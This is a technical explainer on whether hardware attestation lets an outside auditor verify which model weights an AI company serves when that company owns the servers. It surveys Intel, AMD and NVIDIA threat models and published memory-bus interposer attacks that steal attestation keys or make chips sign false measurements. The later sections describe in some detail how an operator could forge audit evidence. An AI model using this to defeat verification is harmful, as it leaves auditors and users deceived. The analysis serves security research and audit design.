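# Verifying an AI operator who owns the confidential computing hardware

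## What does attestation say about the model a provider is serving?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that isolate a program from the rest of the machine it runs on and let the machine sign a statement of what the program is. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA build these features into server chips. The typical buyer rents computers from a cloud company and doesn't want that company to read its data. Researchers have also proposed using the signed statement to let an outsider check that an AI company serves the model it claims to serve.

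In that check, the operator is the company that serves the model and is being examined. The auditor is an outside body, private or public, that has approved a specific set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine how it responds) and wants proof that users' answers come from those weights. In the hard case, the operator also owns the data centre, so the machine that signs the proof belongs to the company being examined.

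### What an auditor can learn from the answers

After approving a model, the auditor can only send text to the live service and read the replies, as any customer does. Nothing in the replies identifies the weights that produced them, and the operator has a commercial reason to change those weights, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, as is a quantized copy, which stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that providers may quietly serve quantized or fine-tuned variants. Fine-tuning is more worrying than quantization for a safety audit, since a little extra training can undo the behaviour the auditor tested for.

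*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting model substitution as a hypothesis test. The provider is honest if, for every prompt, the live service produces each possible answer with the same probability as the advertised model would. Most of the available tests did badly against a provider trying to hide a substitution. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy scored about 50 percent, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier reaches about 98 percent when telling different models apart. Benchmarks helped little, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.17 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84. A statistical comparison of output distributions lost its power when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy. Even with the randomness in text generation switched off,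 answers from commercial services never exactly matched a local run of the same model across 100 prompts, probably because different chips and serving software alter the arithmetic, so an auditor who required exact matches would accuse honest companies.

Tests of which model a provider is serving have improved somewhat. Zhu and colleagues report one that needs few queries and avoids patterns a cheating provider could spot. It requires a local copy of the authentic model, which an auditor may well have. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 endpoints at three "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Of those endpoints, 45.83 percent failed a fingerprint check. These resellers are a disreputable part of the market, so the failure rate is weak evidence about the large AI companies. But any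 test of this kind samples only some answers at one time, and as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution, any provider's service that passes during one measurement window may route the next request somewhere else.

### What the hardware signs

Attestation addresses the problem by examining the machine. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from all other software on the computer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, lists three properties: the operating system cannot read the program's memory, debugging tools do not work on the program, and the TEE can produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code. Early TEEs protected a single process. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine with its own operating system, known as a confidential virtual machine. An AI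 server needs this broader protection because it depends on drivers, libraries and much other software.

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor's TEE machinery computes a hash of its initial memory, called the measurement. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. Changing even one byte of the starting image produces a completely different measurement.

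The attestation report consists of the measurement and a few other fields, signed by a key held in the hardware. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps Intel machines use to sign it. The processor first gathers the measurements and attaches a code that only it can compute. The host's ordinary software, which is untrusted, carries this bundle to a small Intel program called the quoting enclave. The quoting enclave checks the code to make sure the host altered nothing, then signs the bundle. Intel calls the result a quote. Anyone who extracts the private signing key, called the attestation key, can sign false quotes.

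An auditor also has to know that the key belongs to a real Intel or AMD chip. For this purpose, the manufacturer supplies a chain of certificates running from the chip's key up to a root key that the manufacturer publishes. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) follows the field's standard vocabulary and calls these certificates endorsements. The expected measurements, which the auditor compares with the reported one, are called reference values.

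A valid attestation report establishes that a genuine chip launched a virtual machine with a known starting image, but it does not yet contain anything about the model.

### From the weight digest to a signed report

The launch measurement usually omits the weights because one program can serve many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the program inside the TEE as a generic loader, which starts up empty and then receives whatever model its owner sends. Its measurement would therefore be the same for the approved weights and for any others. The remedy Imamura sketches is to make the inference server open source, measure it, and have it hash the weights.

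Take an 8-billion-parameter model, a file of about 15 gigabytes. The procedure runs like this.

1. The auditor computes H(W), the hash of the audited weights W, and publishes it. This string is the weight digest.
2. The auditor reads the source code of the inference server, compiles it, and works out the measurement that a virtual machine containing it should have.
3. The operator launches the server in a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware records the actual measurement, m.
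4. The server loads a weight file into protected memory and hashes what it has loaded. Call the result h. The server also generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, with public half k.
5. The auditor sends a nonce n, a random number for one-time use. The server computes d = H(n ‖ h ‖ k), where ‖ means joining the strings end to end, and places d in a field of the report that software may fill as it likes. The hardware signs m and d together.
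6. The operator returns the signed report along with h and k, and the auditor recomputes d and checks everything.

| What the auditor checks | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The signature, and the certificates up to the manufacturer's root | No genuine chip signed this report |
| The nonce n | The operator is replaying an old report |
| The measurement m against the reference value | The machine started with different software |
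| The digest h against the published H(W) | The server loaded different weights |

In this procedure, the hardware signs a hash supplied by the server without inspecting the weights. The auditor trusts the hash only because they have read the server's code and the measurement shows that this code is running. The conclusion about the model therefore depends on the program hashing the bytes it will actually use and refusing to load anything else afterwards.

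Attestation must cover more than the base weights. A small adapter file can change a model's behaviour without altering those weights, so the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the adapter in the hash. That design hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses the hash in every later attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues also hash the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model reads.

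Reading the source code is not enough either, because the operator could compile something else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which two people compiling the same source get identical files, so that the auditor can compile it independently and compare the results. If the server is closed-source, the auditor has only what Imamura describes as a bare identifier. A matching measurement shows that a program with a certain hash is running, but the auditor has to take the vendor's word for what that program does.

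Without the public key k in the report, an operator could run one machine as claimed for the auditor and answer customers from another, and the report would be valid but useless. With k, a user can encrypt a prompt so that only the attested machine can read it, which means the answer has to come from that machine or at least pass through code that the auditor has read. The guarantee covers only connections that use such a key, so an operator who attests one of a thousand servers has proved something about only that server.

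### Adding the GPU's evidence

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory and firmware. A quote from the CPU does not by itself cover the GPUs. If the virtual machine sent approved weights to a GPU with doctored firmware, the weight digest would still match.

NVIDIA therefore fuses a private signing key into each of its confidential computing GPUs at manufacture, and the GPU uses it to sign its own report on its firmware and configuration. This report doesn't include the weight digest, which stays on the CPU side. To link the two, the GPU and the confidential virtual machine exchange keys when the virtual machine starts and encrypt the connection between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the setup of this session in the CPU's quote and add the GPU's report to the evidence, so the auditor can tell that this GPU was working with this virtual machine.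 Otherwise, an operator could present a report from a different GPU that was properly configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on servers with several GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt the traffic among themselves.

NVIDIA runs a verification service that checks the GPU report and the Intel or AMD measurements against a list of known-good values. An auditor who uses it relies on NVIDIA both to make the GPU and to check its report.

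Confidential computing reduces throughput only modestly when the software is configured well. On a server with eight B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with stock software. NVIDIA reports losses between 1 and 7.5 percent on its newer B300. Both sources have a commercial interest in the technology, since Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. However, an academic study by Cai and colleagues also found a loss of under 3 percent on an older H100 handling 64 requests at once, though the loss was about 15 percent with a single request. None of these figures measures how much frequent attestation would slow a server. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so any assurance about what happens afterward depends on the measured software behaving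 as its source code specifies.

### Three schemes that tie an audit to the weights

Knowing that the operator serves weights with a certain digest is useful only if something is known about those weights. Three recent proposals link the digest to the results of an audit.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme that runs the audit itself inside a TEE. The developer sends in encrypted weights, the auditor sends in encrypted test questions, and neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that binds the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score, and the statement goes into a public log. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches that statement, hashes the weights it has received, and aborts if the hashes differ. Each answer comes with its own attestation linking the model, the prompt, the response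 and the audit score. A quantized copy of the model has a different hash and would fail the hash check, so a TEE does the quantizing and signs a statement that the quantized weights came from the original ones.

Their prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro offered no GPU, and the enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 for an ordinary GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper gives the overhead over GPU inference as 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the ratio for the unprotected CPU, and the ratio for the enclave is about 48. Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU. They expect an overhead as low as five times from a version built on confidential GPUs, and the throughput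 measurements above suggest that the overhead for serving, at least, could be much lower than that.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used a confidential GPU, the NVIDIA H100, with Intel TDX. Their system attests to individual operations. It can attest that fine-tuning a given base model on a given dataset produced a given model, that a model got a given score on a test, or that a model gave a given answer to a given question. An auditor can chain these statements because the hash of the model produced by one operation matches the hash of the model used in the next.

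For a single question to Llama-3.1-8B, attestation raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Hashing took about 27 seconds, and producing the signed evidence took less than one. In a session of 50 prompts, hashing still took only 28 seconds, and the extra time fell to 11.4 percent of the total. Almost all the overhead comes from reading and hashing 15 gigabytes, so it would be negligible for a server that does this once at startup and then runs for a week. Formal verification of the protocol also confirmed that an attacker who controls the host's software cannot forge or replay the evidence, assuming the signing keys stay secret.

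In Imamura's design for auditing closed-source artifacts, a TEE runs an open-source audit program on a private artifact and signs a certificate that binds the artifact's hash to the verdict. For a language model, the artifact is the weight file and the verdict could be a score on a test of resistance to malicious prompts. The user's software then compares the hash in the certificate with the hash that the inference server reports. The prototype only audited a script. It ran Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security flaws, inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects single processes. It did not use a model or a GPU, and the paper gives no cost figures. Imamura also acknowledges that a developer can run many audits and publish only the flattering ones. This limit applies to any scheme in which the developer chooses which certificates to show, so the auditor has to prescribe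 the test in advance.

The three papers differ most on physical attacks, which matter a great deal when the operator owns the machine. Schnabl and colleagues include attackers with physical access in their threat model and rely on memory encryption to stop them. Chantasantitam and colleagues put such attacks out of scope and name two of them, tapping the memory bus and swapping the GPU. Imamura also excludes them from the formal analysis but addresses them in the discussion, because researchers had by then extracted attestation keys with equipment costing less than a thousand dollars. He recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, host the audit machines. That seems right, but it protects only the certificate about the weights. The report about which weights are in service still comes from the machine that serves them, and his advice doesn't cover that machine if it is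 in the operator's own building.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

Cai and colleagues write that TEEs move trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. This is a fair summary for someone buying model access through a reputable cloud, but not for everyone.

The auditor relies on Intel or AMD to have designed the isolation properly, kept the root keys safe and certified only genuine chips, and on NVIDIA to have done the same for the GPU. The auditor must also either trust the people who wrote and compiled the inference server or redo their work. Any of these parties could make a mistake that a dishonest operator could exploit, but none of them gains much from helping a particular AI company deceive a particular auditor.

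Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the service provider, which holds the machine, must guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware root of trust, for instance by leaking its private key. They list attacks that need physical access and hardware tampered with before installation among the risks to the whole system. Their typical service provider is a cloud company, separate from both the model owner and the user. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues also separates the AI company from the holder of the hardware. Amazon made the hardware and kept it in its own buildings, and an AI company using the scheme there would be a tenant that never touches the server.

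Chip makers don't promise that their hardware will withstand most physical attacks, so in practice protection against those attacks depends on the good conduct of whoever holds the hardware. An auditor might reasonably accept this when checking a tenant that rents machines from Amazon. But when the operator being checked owns the data centre, the auditor has to rely on that same operator for assurance that the attestation key has not leaked.

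## Why do Intel, AMD and NVIDIA leave physical attacks out?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each publish a threat model for confidential computing, which sets out the attackers a product should withstand. All three exclude most attacks by someone who can open the server and touch its parts. The exact exclusions differ, and Intel promises less today than it did in an older document.

### What each company excludes

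In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP in January 2020, AMD (2020) claims that memory encryption can block a cold boot attack, in which someone takes the memory chips and analyses them offline. AMD treats tampering with the memory bus (the wiring between processor and memory) while a virtual machine runs as "out of scope". Its reason is that such attacks are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources.

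In 2025, researchers attacked running servers with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module and observe or alter their traffic. In two bulletins, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (30 September 2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (28 October 2025), AMD declined to release mitigations because the attacks fell outside its published threat model. Both bulletins cite a table in the 2020 white paper, which has two entries for physical attacks: cold boot, and manipulation of the bus while the virtual machine is running. The October attack was neither, since it only read encrypted traffic on a running machine. AMD still excluded it on the ground that "physical vector attacks are out of scope", a broader exclusion than any the white paper spells out.

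Intel used to describe physical attackers in more detail. An undated Intel white paper on TDX names a "Hardware Adversary" as one of two main opponents. Its example is a cloud company's technician who connects to the memory bus. Intel claims improved defences against a limited set of this technician's methods, including cold boot and some ways of capturing, modifying and relocating memory contents on a running machine. A summary table lists hardware attacks that extract plaintext (unencrypted data) among the threats TDX stops. The physical attack that Intel explicitly excludes from TDX's protection is replay, in which the attacker records encrypted memory and later puts the old copy back. An earlier edition also excluded replay.

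Intel later claimed less protection. After researchers used interposers against SGX, Intel replied that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. When researchers extended one of these attacks to newer processors, Intel's announcement of 28 October, *TEE.fail* (2025), left the out-of-scope statement unchanged. In an April 2026 technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) rates confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial", whereas the TDX white paper gave an unqualified yes. Intel traces its exclusion to a paper it published in 2021, but that paper is about SGX, so a TDX customer who had read only the TDX white paper had some reason to expect more protection.

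NVIDIA's undated deployment documentation lists "physical attack" last among the things confidential computing does not protect against, without distinguishing between reading a bus and tampering with it. NVIDIA says in the same passage that people with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data centre staff, shouldn't be able to see model weights "through normal platform control". Opening a server to fit an interposer is presumably not normal platform control, but a hurried reader could easily miss that qualification.

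### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

A confidential virtual machine's data leaves the processor whenever it goes to main memory, so the processor encrypts it on the way out. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS. AES is a standard cipher that turns a block of 16 bytes into a different block of 16 bytes under a secret key. XTS adds a tweak, a value that the processor computes from the block's physical address in memory with another secret key. For plaintext P, tweak T and key K, the ciphertext is

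C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E_K is AES encryption and ⊕ combines two strings of bits, giving 1 wherever they differ. The tweak makes the same data look different at different addresses. But the formula contains nothing that changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for machines, current TEEs use either AES-XTS or its close relative AES-XEX, and both behave this way.

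A toy version with single digits shows the effect. Suppose the secret key is a table that sends 0 to 7, 1 to 4, 2 to 9, 3 to 0, 4 to 2, 5 to 8, 6 to 1, 7 to 5, 8 to 3 and 9 to 6. To encrypt a digit, the processor adds the address's tweak, looks up the result in the table, and adds the tweak again, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The tweak is 3 for address A and 6 for address B.

| Write | Address | Data | After adding the tweak | After the table | Ciphertext |
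|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

An attacker watching the bus sees the encrypted values 5, 3 and then 5 again at address A. Even without the key, they can tell that the first and third values decrypt to the same data. If they learn that 5 at this address stands for 1, for instance by sending the program an input that makes it store a 1, they can recognize that 1 whenever the 5 reappears. Over time they build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings for that address.

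Real blocks have too many possible values to list, but Intel warns that an attacker can build a dictionary for data that takes only a few values, such as flags and small counters. A cache line, the 64-byte unit in which processors move data to and from memory, consists of four blocks, each with its own dictionary. Because such dictionaries are possible, Intel calls its confidentiality partial. The encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, as in a cold boot attack, but an interposer can record the ciphertext at the same address for as long as the machine runs.

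Intel suggests that programmers mix random values into sensitive data. If a program does this only once, the dictionary just gets larger, so the program has to use new random values at every write and needs extra memory to store them. People without hardware tools can exploit the weakness too. Wilke, whose doctoral thesis criticises the trend towards deterministic memory encryption, shows that an attacker can learn about the plaintext by monitoring ciphertexts for changes.

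### Why old data still decrypts

Encryption hides data but does not by itself show that the data is correct. Integrity guarantees that the data a program reads from memory is data it wrote there, and freshness guarantees that it is the latest version. An attacker who replays memory breaks freshness by restoring an older version that the program did write.

Suppose the digit at address A records whether an inference server may still load a weight file (1 for yes, 0 for no). The server starts with 1, which appears on the bus as 5. It loads the audited weights, hashes them and writes 0, which appears as 3. An attacker who recorded the earlier 5 now puts it back. To decrypt it, the processor subtracts 3 to get 2, reads the table backwards to turn 2 into 4, and subtracts 3 again to get 1. The server reads 1 and will accept another weight file, even though its attestation report describes the audited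 one. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the processor had encrypted the old value correctly for that address.

If the attacker had made up a ciphertext instead, say 9, the processor would have decrypted it to 6, a value the server never wrote. With plain AES-XTS, the processor cannot detect this either. A real attacker would also have to find the right block among billions, and could not easily choose what an invented ciphertext decrypts to. AMD makes a similar point in its white paper and adds that replay works better when the attacker knows what the old data was.

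A message authentication code, or MAC, restores integrity. The processor computes this short tag from the ciphertext and a secret key, stores it beside the data, and checks it at every read. The check would almost certainly catch an invented ciphertext, but not an old one replayed with its old tag, because the two still match. To detect replay, the processor has to store information about the latest write where the attacker cannot reach it.

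### From 128 megabytes to a terabyte

Early SGX could detect when an attacker replaced protected memory with an old copy. It kept a counter for each line of memory, increased it at every write, and used it to calculate the line's tag, so an old copy no longer matched. There were too many counters to fit inside the processor, and an attacker could have replayed any left in ordinary memory. Intel therefore arranged them in a tree, where further counters protected groups of counters, up to a small set at the top that stayed on the chip. With this design, Chakrabarti, Leslie-Hurd and colleagues at Intel could present SGX as protection from "untrusted hardware", with strong confidentiality, integrity and replay protection.

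The first version of SGX had a small protected area, 128 megabytes according to *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025). That is enough for a password manager or a fingerprint matcher, but the 15-gigabyte model from the earlier worked example is about 120 times larger.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), first published by Intel in March 2021, explains why Intel gave up the tree. Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications into protected memory, on servers with more than one processor. Keeping more counters on the chip would have enlarged the protected area only in proportion to the space they took up. Each level added to the tree would have multiplied the area by eight, so going from 128 megabytes to the 512 gigabytes that a later server processor protects would have taken four more levels. But every level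 takes up memory and may require another memory access when the processor reads or writes data. Intel's engineers concluded that without the tree, only a small delay for encryption would remain. In a support note, Intel confirms that the switch to AES-XTS made the larger area possible, up to a terabyte on a server with two processors.

Johnson and colleagues dropped replay protection for memory but kept it, along with confidentiality and integrity, on the link between two processors in the same server, which is also exposed. Replay protection adds much less overhead on a link, where both ends only have to count messages, than in memory, where every line needs its own counter.

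For main memory, Intel replaced the tree with a check against hostile software. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and Intel uses one to mark each line that SGX has written. If ordinary software tries to read a marked line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an SGX program reads one of its lines after ordinary software has overwritten it, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. TDX uses a similar mark. Someone who controls the memory bus can copy the mark along with the data, so the check does not stop physical replay.

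AMD reached a similar result in a different way. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and the processor lets only the owner write to that page. AMD's stated integrity guarantee is that a virtual machine must read back the value it last wrote or get an error. The table doesn't ensure full freshness, because it controls only requests that go through the server's own hardware checks, and an interposer changes the data after those checks.

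The protections that Johnson and colleagues and Intel's 2026 paper list against physical attacks on memory compare as follows.

| Intel memory protection | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX, with counters and tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX, as described in 2021 | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | No | No |
| SGX or TDX, logical integrity mode | Partial | No | No |
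| SGX or TDX, cryptographic integrity mode | Partial | Partial | No |

The last row describes an option on some newer processors that stores a MAC of about 28 bits with each cache line. Intel recommends it against one of the 2025 attacks. The MAC is stored in the error-correction memory, so it uses no extra bandwidth but leaves less room for correcting ordinary memory faults. It doesn't stop an attacker from replaying an old line with its old MAC.

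Dropping the tree was probably the right tradeoff for most buyers. Few would have paid for a server that protected only a hundred-odd megabytes, and did so slowly, and confidential computing for large AI models would hardly exist if the vendors had kept the tree. But the choice relied on someone else keeping attackers away from the memory bus.

### The case for relying on the data centre

The physical host is normally a cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. The customer trusts this company as the physical host but distrusts it as the operator of the hypervisor.

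It makes practical sense to trust a cloud provider's physical security while distrusting its administrators. An administrator, or a criminal with a stolen password, can attack many machines remotely through the hypervisor, whereas an interposer attack requires someone to open a particular server and install a part. As *TEE Anchor* points out, someone who cannot reach the machine cannot carry out such an attack, so a guarded data centre offers real protection. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that cloud providers would risk their reputation by attacking their own customers' machines.

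Intel puts some of the responsibility on the customer. In its reply to the SGX attacks, it advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and it suggests that owners can show which machines they control. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide this information, so the customer has to get it separately.

Other parts of the defence are weaker. AMD argued in 2020 that bus attacks are very complex, which is less convincing now that the equipment can cost less than a thousand dollars. The primer argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to place physical attacks outside the threat model. The attacks do confirm that customers should not count on protection against them, but that doesn't settle whether the vendors should have excluded them. By the primer's reasoning, no successful physical attack could ever count against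 the vendors' decision.

### What buyers hear

The companies have also encouraged buyers to expect more protection than the products provide. Johnson and colleagues write that most hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", but the design they describe in the same paper removes protection against physical replay. Singh's 2021 slides, *SEV-SNP Overview*, recommend AMD's product for any scenario where "the hosting environment cannot be trusted", but the next slide limits its physical protection to offline attacks such as cold boot. Intel's TDX white paper offers customers a way to avoid having to trust the cloud platform's operators.

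Some designers assume more protection against physical attacks than the vendors promise. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes that the host has full physical control of the machine but cannot forge attestation signatures. By then, Intel had acknowledged that physical attackers could use interposers to attack SGX attestation keys, and an SGX program signs TDX quotes. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes more cautiously that users of Intel's and AMD's products have to trust the machine's location.

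The French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, made this criticism officially in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* on 1 October 2025. ANSSI objects that commercial providers often present the technology as equal to running a workload on one's own premises, which would mean that it resists physical attack, although the hardware vendors explicitly exclude such attacks. It warns that physical attackers may extract keys or replay memory, and that either would "void all guarantees provided by remote attestation".

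ANSSI also judges confidential computing not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks, even if the administrator never touches the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly got around its protections over the past decade, and the software inside a confidential virtual machine needs hardening against a host that may feed it malicious inputs. On current cloud services, customers cannot verify every piece of software that starts their confidential virtual machine, because the provider supplies some of it and doesn't always let them inspect it. None of the main platforms has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

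Some of these objections count less against using attestation to check an AI operator. An operator that owns its servers could publish all the startup software and let the auditor compile it, which would address the complaint that cloud software can't be verified.

ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an additional layer of defence, because they make attacks by other tenants and direct reading of memory harder. For customers who think their provider may be hostile, it recommends moving to a provider they trust or using dedicated hardware in a physically controlled environment. An auditor cannot follow that advice without the operator's cooperation, because the answers it wants to check come from the operator's machines.

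## What have physical attacks on these systems shown?

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, university researchers published four interposer attacks on Intel's and AMD's confidential computing. The parts cost about $50 to $1,000. Each attack let the researchers forge attestation reports on at least one platform, and the forged reports pass the usual checks.

WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus and exploit the deterministic encryption. Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with memory and exploit the lack of integrity and freshness checks. The attacker generally also needs control of the host's operating system or hypervisor, which an operator has on its own servers.

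### Stealing the key that signs

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, an attack on servers that use DDR4, the older of the two memory generations now in use. According to Briefly's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer*, they extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status", using basic electrical tools and equipment bought online. Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that the attack took about 45 minutes and cost under $1,000. With the key, an attacker could forge SGX quotes and decrypt the private data of blockchain networks that rely on them.

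WireTap alone would not have worried an auditor of large AI models much. Intel (2025) points out that both WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. An auditor could have asked for newer machines.

*TEE.fail*, a poster published in October 2025 by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers. A hobbyist can build it from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The team used the interposer on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on AMD's Zen 5.

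On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation depend on the same Intel program, which runs in an SGX enclave and holds the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted this certifying key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated "UpToDate", its label for a machine with current security updates. Using it, they certified their own attestation keys and could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

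A forger with the stolen key passes all four of the auditor's checks from the first section:

- The signature leads back to Intel's root key, because the stolen key belongs to a real Intel chip.
- The forger copies the auditor's nonce into the report, so the report is new.
- The forger writes in the measurement the auditor expects.
- The forger supplies the published digest of the audited weights, whatever weights are in use.

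An operator with the leaked key can produce a valid report without running a TEE. A valid report therefore shows only that someone holds a key from a genuine Intel chip, and is not reliable evidence about the software or the model. Chuang and colleagues note that the leaked key can sign forged reports for any CPU, so an operator would need to open only one server to produce false evidence about many. The operator could then remove the interposer and keep the key. Intel can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft.

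A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". The three minutes almost certainly don't include building the equipment and preparing the software. An operator has plenty of time for both, so the exact figure matters less here than it would for an intruder in someone else's data centre.

The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from intercepting data on the memory bus. They did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. One likely reason is that AMD signs attestation reports on a separate processor inside the chip, the Platform Security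 Processor (PSP). In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe the PSP as having its own internal memory, whereas Intel's equivalent program uses main memory.

Even so, stealing a server's own keys could be enough to deceive an auditor. If the operator extracts the private key that decrypts users' prompts, another machine running different weights can read the prompts and answer them. The attestation report would still be accurate, but it would describe a machine that isn't answering the users. Nobody has demonstrated this against an AI service, but Chuang and colleagues did something similar on Intel hardware. They extracted a private key directly from an SGX program belonging to the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain the network's master key. They did not need the attestation key, so better protection for that key alone would not have stopped them.

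### Borrowing a GPU from another computer

The same researchers tested applications built on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running software in TDX. Once they could forge the CPU's evidence, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. They did this with an application that hosts programming notebooks and another that provides a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

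The researchers did this without breaking the GPU. Its report was genuine, and its signing key stayed inside it. But only the CPU's evidence ties a GPU to a particular virtual machine, as in the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, so an operator who can forge the CPU's quote can also fake that tie. With a stolen Intel key, an operator could use a properly configured GPU to produce evidence while serving customers from ordinary GPUs.

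Chuang and colleagues separated the machine that supplied the hardware evidence from the machine that did the work. After that, nothing in the evidence would reveal which weights the second machine had loaded. Their attack is the closest published work has come to the fraud an auditor worries about, although they did not replace an audited model with another one.

### Making a genuine chip sign a false measurement

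Battering RAM and DDRop are active attacks, which change what the processor reads from memory. They can produce false reports without stealing the signing key, because the genuine hardware signs an incorrect measurement.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM in autumn 2025. The attack works on DDR4 and uses an interposer placed between the processor and memory. KU Leuven puts the cost of the hardware at less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and later redirects memory accesses, so startup checks don't catch it. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the attack gave full read and write access to SGX memory and falsified attestation for AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines. Some of the same researchers had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering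 RAM bypassed them because the memory hardware had not changed.

DDR5 uses a different command format, which makes this way of redirecting memory impractical. For almost a year, the published interposer attacks on DDR5 could read data but not alter it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) changed that in September 2026 with an interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using the old data.

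The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 when the team built ten, excluding research and assembly. An attacker can install the board in minutes and do the rest in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. The researchers published their designs and code, so a later attacker would save much of the research cost.

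According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. The researchers discarded writes and so gained control over the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach.

In one test, researchers switched another confidential virtual machine into debug mode, in which the host can read its memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working. They then copied the machine's memory and restored the original settings, and the machine's attestation status did not change. The attack worked only in TDX's logical integrity mode, which is the default.

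The other test matters more to an auditor. The researchers started their own virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. When the machine requested an attestation report, TDX issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack also worked in cryptographic integrity mode, which Intel had suggested as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

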